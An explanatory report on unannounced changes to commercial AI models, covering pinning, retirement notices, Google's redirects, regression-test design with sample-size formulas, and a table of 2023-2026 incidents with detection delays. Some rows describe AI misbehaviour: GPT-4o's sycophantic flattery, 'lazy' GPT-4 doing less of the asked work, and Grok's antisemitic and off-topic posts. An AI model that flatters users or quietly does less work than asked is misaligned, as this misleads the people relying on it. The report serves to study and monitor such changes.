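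API monitoring also misses changes that a provider makes only in its consumer apps. According to xAI, Grok's July fault affected only the bot on X, so monitoring xAI's API would not have revealed it, although Chauvin and colleagues cite Grok's three altered instructions as a reason to monitor APIs. In September 2025, ChatGPT's safety router was already sending some GPT-4o messages to other models, while their study was recording no changes at any of OpenAI's 19 API endpoints.

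## How developers protect themselves with version pinning and regression tests

API monitoring alerts a developer that a model's answers have shifted, but she still has to check whether her own product works. Developers protect themselves mainly by pinning a snapshot, so that the model changes only when they choose, and by keeping a regression test, a fixed set of checks to run before and after a change. Pinning takes almost no effort, but it doesn't cover everything that can change, and it ends when the provider retires the snapshot.

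### What each provider promises

OpenAI's staff have said repeatedly that models in the API don't change silently. Willison (2023) quotes Logan Kilpatrick as saying "the models are static there." In a June 2025 post preserved by Willison (2025), Ted Sanders, a research manager, wrote that OpenAI would release any changed model under a new API name, with the sole exception of the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest`. In February 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.2 Instant "in ChatGPT and the API" but gave no new name. OpenAI's API names for chat models usually end in `chat-latest`, so this update probably reached developers through an alias too.

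| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names that should stay on one version | Dated snapshots, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | Full model IDs, such as `claude-sonnet-4-6` | Version names, such as `gemini-3.7-flash`, until Google redirects them |
| Names that move | `chat-latest` | Short aliases for models before the 4.6 generation | Names ending in `latest` |
| Notice before retirement | At least 6 months; 3 for specialized models; possibly 2 weeks for previews | At least 60 days | In 2026, anything from none to 15 weeks |
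| Requests after that date | Fail | Fail | Fail, or go to a newer model |

Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, from 2025, says the company usually moved an alias to a new snapshot within a week of its release, and recommends dated versions for production. Google moved `gemini-flash-latest` at least twice in 2026, the first time to a preview model.

A snapshot typically lasts one to two and a half years. OpenAI will shut down its August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 after 16 months. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists November 30, 2026 as the retirement date for the September 2025 snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is after 14 months.

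Notice of a shutdown can also be shorter than developers expect. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. That is three months' notice, and OpenAI's policy sets a minimum of six unless it counts the models as specialized. The policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance, but OpenAI's deprecations page lists no such reason for these models. A developer complained on OpenAI's forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

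Retirement dates may also differ between platforms. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own for Claude. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a thread on Google's forum, a user found that one Google platform listed October 20, 2026, while another had announced no date.

### Google's redirects

A fixed model name can become an alias when the provider retires the model. On February 26, 2026, Google announced that it would shut down `gemini-3-pro-preview` on March 9. On March 9, it pointed the name at `gemini-3.1-pro-preview`, so programs using the old name kept running on a different model when they should have stopped with an error. Google reportedly did something similar in May 2025 with a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro that had a date in its name.

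Google has since redirected stable models too, not just previews, where developers might expect it. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on August 13, 2026, then deprecated it on October 8 and began routing requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also deprecated 3.5 Flash and began routing those requests to 3.6 Flash. Google's release notes contain no earlier warning of either change.

According to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that collects companies' announcements, Google will make a bigger change on December 1, 2026, when it starts answering requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` with `gemini-3.8-flash`. The new model belongs to a different product line. Google gave 29 days' notice. In September, it had said the 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would remain available until further notice.

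Google announced all of the 2026 redirects, so only developers who don't read the notes would be unaware of them. Many customers would also rather have a different model than a broken product. But a redirect, unlike an error, may go unnoticed until somebody complains. Google's *Gemini 弃用*, an older Chinese version of its deprecation page, said that a model's endpoint stops working after shutdown.

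### What pinning leaves open

Even before a provider retires a snapshot, changes to the software around it can alter its answers. Huang found a small drift in a pinned Claude model. Developers who pin a version therefore still need to rerun their tests from time to time, and a statistical monitor that is cheap to run can help them decide when.

Pinning a model version only postpones changes until that version is retired. A developer who pinned GPT-4o's August 2024 snapshot can avoid new models for 29 months, but switching to OpenAI's recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, then brings more than two years of changes at once. On OpenAI's forum, one developer asked the company to keep GPT-4.1 until there was a "genuine behavioral replacement".

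Pinning lets a developer run the same requests on both models before switching, as OpenAI advises, but only while the old model still works. In October 2026, a forum user was looking for archived outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo's June 2023 snapshot. The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. OpenAI once recommended GPT-5.5 to users of the GPT-5 snapshot, according to a table quoted in the forum thread *Clarification needed*, but by mid-November 2026 it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol.

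### What updates did to four prompts

The best illustration of why a developer should test her own prompts is a few years old. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, asked five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family to label online text as toxic or non-toxic. The models came out between March 2022 and September 2023. The researchers used 1,000 comments from a platform called Civil Comments and 174 discussions from GitHub, and tried four prompts on each set:

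- a plain instruction
- the same instruction placed after the text
- a detailed description of what counts as toxic
- the plain instruction with two labeled examples.

They treated every pair of an older and a newer model as a possible update, which gave 80 comparisons. Accuracy fell in 47 of them (58.8%), and by more than 5 points in 33 of those. But the comparisons overlap, so one weak model can count several times. By the published scores, accuracy fell in 24 of the 32 moves to the newest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, and in 23 of the other 48 comparisons.

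Most of these updates were switches between openly different models, but one could have happened silently because OpenAI moved the alias `gpt-3.5-turbo` from its March 2023 snapshot to its June one. On Civil Comments, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the plain instruction and rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with the prompt that included examples. A developer who had tested both prompts in the spring and chosen the plain instruction for its higher accuracy would have been using the less accurate prompt by summer.

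The same update could also raise accuracy on one set of texts and lower it on another. When the researchers moved from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, accuracy rose by an average of 11.8 points on Civil Comments and fell by 16.8 points on GitHub. Even a true claim from the provider that the new model detected toxicity better on average would have been little help to a developer working with GitHub discussions.

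### Building a regression suite

Suppose a housing charity has built a letter-writing tool on Quill's API and wants to know whether it can move to a new snapshot. Its developer starts by collecting cases from real use, with names removed. She includes common requests, rare but serious ones such as eviction notices, and every request that failed before she fixed it.

The mix of cases in a test suite affects the scores. Only 41 of the 1,000 Civil Comments texts were toxic, so a program that called everything non-toxic would have scored 95.9%, higher than any combination of model and prompt in the study. Similarly, a model that handles eviction notices badly could still score well on a suite that contains few of them.

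Next, she writes down what counts as a pass. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) calls such rules production contracts. In its example of a coding assistant, at least 95% of database code must pass its tests, all structured output must have the right format, and no code may violate the security rules. For the charity, a program can check that a letter has the right address and cites the right clause of the lease, but a person may have to judge whether the letter is firm enough. If another model judges this instead, she should pin that model too, because a change in the judge could look like a change in Quill.

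Even a test that allows no failures can miss errors if it has too few cases. If Quill gets the address wrong in 5% of letters, it will still get the address right in 20 letters in a row about 36% of the time.

She then runs each case several times, because one failure may be due to chance. Ma and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to reduce this variation in their accuracy tests, but that option is disappearing. Anthropic rejects custom temperatures on Claude 4.7 and later models, and Google deprecated the setting in July 2026.

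Running test cases repeatedly on the old model may not show which ones an update will break. Ma and colleagues ran each input 20 times at a temperature of 0.7 to estimate each model's confidence in its answers. In 63.8% of the cases where an update turned a right answer into a wrong one, the old model had given the same label every time.

Then she compares the two versions by category. In the GitHub data, 90% of the newly wrong answers concerned toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set. Discussions that attacked someone's code accounted for 21.6% of the toxic ones but a third of the new errors among them. With only 74 toxic discussions, that second difference is based on few cases, but it gives a developer a specific category to investigate, which a lower overall score would not.

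Finally, she decides whether to switch. If a category falls below its threshold, she can rewrite the prompt and test again, keep the old snapshot for those requests, or have a person check them. Chishti and colleagues call this step a compatibility gate, which blocks an update until someone has reviewed it. This works when the developer chooses which version to call. If the provider has already changed the service behind the same name, she can't block the update and can only limit the damage.

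Chishti and colleagues tested their method on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, each run three to five times. They collected the answers by hand from Claude's web interface, which doesn't let users pin a version, and set their thresholds by intuition. Answers to authentication and database tasks stayed fairly stable across models, but structured output changed more. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data.

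They also noticed that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, and they suggest a silent infrastructure change as the cause. Chance is at least as likely an explanation. If an unchanged model fails each of 25 prompts one time in ten, and someone runs each prompt once today and once tomorrow, there is about a 91% chance that at least one prompt will go from passing to failing.

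The charity should keep its cases, prompts and results in its own files. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI will shut down its evaluation tool and a feature for storing reusable prompts. It recommends that developers move their evaluations to another tool, Promptfoo, and their prompts into their own code.

### How many cases are enough

If two versions have pass rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the developer runs different cases on each, the number of cases she needs per version is about

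$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%.

A developer needs about 680 test cases per version to tell a 90% pass rate from 85%. Detecting a fall from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900. With half as many, the test would miss that fall about half the time.

The test cases have to be different and independent. Running 25 prompts five times each gives 125 answers, but they reveal little about requests unlike those 25. With 25 cases per version, the test would reliably detect only a drop as large as 90% to roughly 57%.

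The developer usually needs fewer cases if she runs the same ones on both versions, because hard cases then count equally against each. Let *b* be the share of cases that passed on the old version and fail on the new one, and *c* the share that failed before and pass now. The fall in the pass rate is *b* − *c*, and the number of cases she needs is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[b+c-(b-c)^2\right]}{(b-c)^2}$$

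Suppose the pass rate falls from 90% to 85% because 8% of the cases break (*b*) and 3% improve (*c*). She then needs about 340 cases instead of 680. If 6% break and 1% improve, she needs about 210. The advantage disappears if a case's result on one version doesn't help predict its result on the other. Then *b* is 13.5% and *c* is 8.5%, and the formula gives 680 again.

Splitting the suite into categories makes this harder, because she needs that many cases in each category where she wants to detect a fall of that size. More categories also mean more false alarms. If she tests ten at the 5% level and nothing has changed, there is a 40% chance that at least one will seem to have changed. Before she rejects a snapshot over one bad category, she can retest it with new cases.

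### When the total stays the same

A suite's overall score can stay level while many individual results change. In the toxicity study, 10.9% of all predictions went from right to wrong after an update. Accuracy did not fall in 33 of the 80 comparisons, but in 29 of those 33, at least one previously correct answer became wrong.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a theoretical paper on running language models safely, propose a simple statistic for this:

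$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here *x* is a request drawn from the system's normal traffic, $\mathcal{D}$, and $g_t(x)$ is the outcome under version *t*, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. In practice, developers estimate *D* as the share of test cases whose outcome differs between two versions.

The charity can use pass and fail as its outcomes. Suppose 900 of its 1,000 test letters pass on the old snapshot and 900 pass on the new one. If 60 letters that used to pass now fail and 60 that used to fail now pass, the total is the same, but *D* is 12%. The developer can read those 120 letters to see what changed. If most of the new failures are eviction notices and most of the improvements are thank-you notes, the new snapshot is worse for the charity, even though the same number of letters pass.

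Some of the changes will be due to chance. As an extreme example, if Quill failed every kind of letter one time in ten, two runs of the same snapshot would disagree on 18% of the cases. The developer therefore needs to run a null test like Kaplan's on the old snapshot before she can interpret the 12%.

Abbas and colleagues point out that the statistic also misses changes that don't alter the outcome. If Quill's letters become longer and more apologetic but still pass every check, *D* won't reflect the change. The charity would find out only if it had written a rule about tone or someone read the letters.

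## How long detection took and who noticed first

A developer with a good regression suite can find a change the day she runs it, but most users have no tests. In the main cases from 2023 to 2026, providers took between 17 hours and 50 days to admit publicly that something had gone wrong.

The dates in this table come from the providers' accounts and from dated public posts. A cell is empty where neither source includes the information. Times in parentheses are measured from the start of the change. "Acknowledged" means the provider's first public statement that something was wrong, which sometimes came weeks before a full explanation and sometimes after the repair.

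| Change | Start | Early public report | Acknowledged | Fix | What caught it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lazy" GPT-4 | Nov 11, 2023, or earlier | Nov 28 | Dec 8 (27 days) | Claimed Jan 25, 2024 (75 days) | User complaints | Never explained |
| Grok, sources to ignore | | Feb 23, 2025 | Feb 23 | Feb 23 | Users who saw the instruction | System prompt |
| GPT-4o, flattery | Apr 24, 2025 | Apr 25 | Apr 27 (3 days) | Rollback from Apr 28 (4 days) | User feedback, OpenAI's monitoring | Weights |
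| Grok, South Africa | May 14, 2025 | May 14 | May 15 (under 2 days) | | Public replies | System prompt |
| o4-mini, content flags | | | June 6, 2025 (under 7 days) | Rollback from June 6 | OpenAI's automated monitoring | Snapshot |
| Grok, antisemitic posts | July 7, 2025 | July 8 | July 8 (17 hours) | Bot disabled July 8 (16 hours) | Public replies | Harness |
| Claude, routing | Aug 5, 2025 | Early August | Sep 9 (35 days) | From Sep 4 (30 days) | User reports | Serving stack |
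| Claude, corrupted text | Aug 25, 2025 | | Probably Aug 29 (4 days) | Opus Aug 28, Sonnet Sep 2 (3 and 8 days) | User reports | Serving stack |
| Claude, token selection | Aug 25, 2025 | | Sep 9 (15 days) | From Sep 4 (10 days) | User reports | Serving stack |
| ChatGPT, "Extended" thinking | Jan 10, 2026 | | Feb 4 (25 days) | Feb 4 (25 days) | | Default setting |
| Claude Code, lower effort | Mar 4, 2026 | Early March | Apr 23 (50 days) | Apr 7 (34 days) | User feedback | Default setting |
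| Claude Code, caching bug | Mar 26, 2026 | | Apr 23 (28 days) | Apr 10 (15 days) | User feedback | Harness |
| Claude Code, length limit | Apr 16, 2026 | | Apr 23 (7 days) | Apr 20 (4 days) | Anthropic's evaluations | System prompt |

Some of these intervals could be a day off. OpenAI (2023) posted its reply about GPT-4 at 4:24 a.m. UTC on December 8, which was still December 7 in California. November 11 is the date of the last update OpenAI mentioned, but if the problem began with GPT-4 Turbo on November 6, the delay was 32 days. For the token-selection fault, the dates on Anthropic's status page differ by a day from those in its postmortem. The August 29 notice about Claude Opus 4.1 matches the corruption fault, but the postmortem doesn't mention the notice.

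Outsiders can sometimes check when a change ended, but rarely when it began. NPR reported that Grok appeared to stop giving text answers by the afternoon of July 8 and posted only images for a while, which agrees with xAI's statement that it disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m. xAI gave no time for its repair in May, which may have been incomplete at first. A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, says some users could apparently still trigger the behavior with a particular phrase.

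### Who noticed first

Users' reports led or contributed to the discovery of at least nine of the 13 changes. OpenAI's automated monitoring caught the o4-mini problem. Anthropic's evaluations caught the length limit in Claude Code, but Anthropic ran them during an investigation that users' complaints had prompted.

xAI gave two accounts of how it learned about Grok's July posts. In its first statement, which PolitiFact (2025) places at about 7 p.m. Eastern time on July 8, xAI said it had acted "since being made aware of the content". It also credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it find problems quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). In a later explanation that Engadget quotes, xAI wrote that it had "observed undesired responses" on the morning of July 8 and started investigating immediately. Both accounts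 could be true, since xAI's staff could have seen the posts in users' screenshots.

The table probably overstates the share of faults that users noticed first. A provider has to explain itself when thousands of people complain, but if it catches a fault before anyone complains, it can fix the fault without telling the public.

### Noticing, believing and finding the cause

Each total is the time it took for users to notice the change, the provider to believe them, and its engineers to find the cause.

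The change to Grok in May was detected and explained quickly. Platformer reported that the replies about South Africa stopped within a few hours, so someone at xAI must have recognized the problem by then. xAI took longer to explain it publicly, but Bloomberg Law had a story about the explanation by 9:50 p.m. California time on May 15, less than 43 hours after the change.

It's harder to say when users first noticed that GPT-4 had become lazy. The table uses a November 28 post, quoted by Digital Trends (2023), from a user who complained that GPT-4 gave him only the first three lines of a table he had asked for. But The Decoder wrote in December that users had been unhappy with GPT-4 "for months", which would include time before GPT-4 Turbo existed. Complaints made before a change can't be about it, but they make complaints that are about it harder to recognize.

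Anthropic seems to have been slow to detect Claude's routing fault mostly because it did not believe users' early complaints. By Anthropic's account, users began reporting worse answers in early August, but the company opened an investigation only in late August. It deployed a fix on September 4. So Anthropic took roughly three weeks to start looking and two weeks or less to find the cause. If many of the early complaints were about ordinary bad answers rather than the fault, users noticed the fault later, and Anthropic was less slow to believe them than it appears.

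Providers have reason to doubt user reports, since dissatisfaction in Chatbot Arena votes rose even for models that hadn't changed. Still, Anthropic gave almost the same explanation in April 2026 as in September 2025, that it couldn't at first distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. Its improvements after the first episode evidently hadn't solved that problem.

The lower effort setting in Claude Code doesn't fit this sequence well. Anthropic began investigating reports in early March, within days of the change, and it already knew what it had changed. It spent the next month trying to make the setting easier to find before it accepted that users wanted the old default back. Finding the cause of the caching bug took more than a week of the 15 days, which left less than eight days for users to notice the bug, Anthropic to start looking and engineers to ship the fix.

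A provider can end a problem without knowing its cause by restoring an older version or switching the service off. OpenAI began rolling back GPT-4o four days after the update started to reach users, but did not publish its "early assessment" of the causes until the eighth day. In July, xAI disabled Grok 16 hours after a faulty update and named a cause about four days after the update.

Finding a cause can take much longer when no visible symptom creates pressure to look for it. Anthropic's engineers worked around an earlier token-selection problem in December 2024 but traced its cause about eight months later, in a code change dated August 11, 2025. On September 9, Anthropic told users it had resolved the later token-selection fault. On September 12, it found that Opus 3 was also affected.

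### What made detection faster or slower

The changes people recognized fastest were mostly ones they could see in a single answer, such as Grok's off-topic replies about South Africa. By contrast, misrouted requests to Claude and a lower effort setting made the work only somewhat worse, and both problems lasted at least 30 days.

The corruption fault is an exception because it lasted eight days on Sonnet 4, even though a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer is as obvious as anything Grok wrote. Anthropic says only a small subset of users might have seen such a greeting, and a person who saw one in a private conversation could easily have dismissed it as a glitch. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process, so it no longer has to rely on users to report them.

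The number of people affected only partly explains how long detection took or who noticed first. The GPT-4o update went to a service with 500 million weekly users, by OpenAI's count, and OpenAI recognized the flattery in three days. But the lower effort setting reached most Claude Code users and lasted 34 days. Although the length limit was in everyone's system prompt, Anthropic says its own tests found it. Grok's February instruction affected only a narrow set of questions, yet users found it within six days of Grok 3's release.

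On August 29, Anthropic accidentally worsened Claude's routing fault, sending many more requests to the wrong servers, and negative reports spiked the same day. This suggests that users are more likely to notice a fault when it affects more requests, although two other faults had started a few days earlier and could have added to the spike.

Grok's answers were public, which probably helped people recognize its faults in May and July. GPT-4o's answers were private, but users made up for this by posting screenshots. The two Grok cases also had shocking symptoms, so they don't show how much the public setting contributed. The table has no case of a subtle fault in a public chatbot, which would be a better test.

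Anthropic cites overlapping changes as one explanation in both of its accounts. The overlap made reports confusing, but given the dates, it can explain only part of the delay. The routing fault had been active for 20 days when the second of the three faults appeared, and the lower effort setting had been in force for 22 days when the caching bug appeared. Overlap more convincingly explains why engineers had trouble finding causes. The GPT-4o update also combined several training changes, which made it hard to tell which one was responsible for the flattery but didn't stop users from recognizing it.

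OpenAI's monitoring could detect the increase in o4-mini's content flags in less than a week because the company was already counting them. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, but it still recognized GPT-4o's flattery within three days because users described it so clearly. Anthropic, by contrast, had measured a slight loss of intelligence before it lowered the effort setting, and decided that faster answers were worth it.

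Thirteen changes at three companies are too few to separate these influences properly. Fast detection is most consistently linked to symptoms that users can recognize from one answer, but most of those cases also involved public posts or a very large audience.

### The changes nobody noticed

Every row in the table is a change that somebody noticed and a provider confirmed, so the table can't show how long detection typically takes or what share of unannounced changes anyone detects.

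Suppose Quill's makers accidentally introduce 100 faults. Users catch ten obvious ones after one day and ten subtle ones after 30 days, and nobody notices the other 80. A list of the known cases would show an average detection delay of 15.5 days, but it would leave out the 80% of faults that were never found.

Recent changes add another bias because only those detected quickly can be on a list yet. A change made in September 2026 that takes a year to discover, for example, can't be listed until September 2027. Comparing 2026 with 2023 would therefore make detection seem to have become faster even if it hadn't.

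API monitoring can flag suspected changes before anyone complains, and these could in principle fill some of the gap, but providers have confirmed very few of them.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) says that developers reported an unannounced change to GPT-4 in March 2023 about 168 hours after it began. The passage cites no source for this, although the paper refers readers to an online dataset for its incidents. The paper also doesn't explain how anyone knew when the change began, which is needed to calculate the delay. The figure is exactly seven days, which suggests a rough estimate, and GPT-4 had only come out that month. The reported symptoms, changes in coding style and in how the model followed instructions, resemble the differences that Chen and colleagues found between GPT-4's March and June snapshots, so Bajaj may have had that study in mind and misdated it. Without a source,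 the 168 hours can't count as a measured delay.

Bajaj also collected 36 AI failures from court documents, company reports, news stories and other public records, and classified 19 of them (53%) as silent because no monitoring alert had revealed them. Bajaj acknowledges that the collection is skewed toward publicly reported incidents, so the 53% figure doesn't apply to AI failures in general. The true share is probably higher because the collection couldn't include failures that nobody discovered.

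The paper's estimate for infrastructure failures also looks too optimistic. It gives a range of 0.1 to 8 hours for detecting them and says that monitoring error rates is enough. The paper lists misrouted requests as an example of this type of failure, but Anthropic's routing fault lasted 30 days before the first fix. The wrong servers returned worse answers instead of error messages, so monitoring error rates would not have detected the fault.

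If the AI Incident Database relies on press reports, it can't include changes that journalists never covered. It has a report on Grok's May change because the replies were strange enough for journalists to write about. Estimating how often people detect harmful changes would require a provider's complete deployment records, including the changes it reversed before anyone complained. Even those records wouldn't identify a harmful change that neither the users nor the provider recognized.
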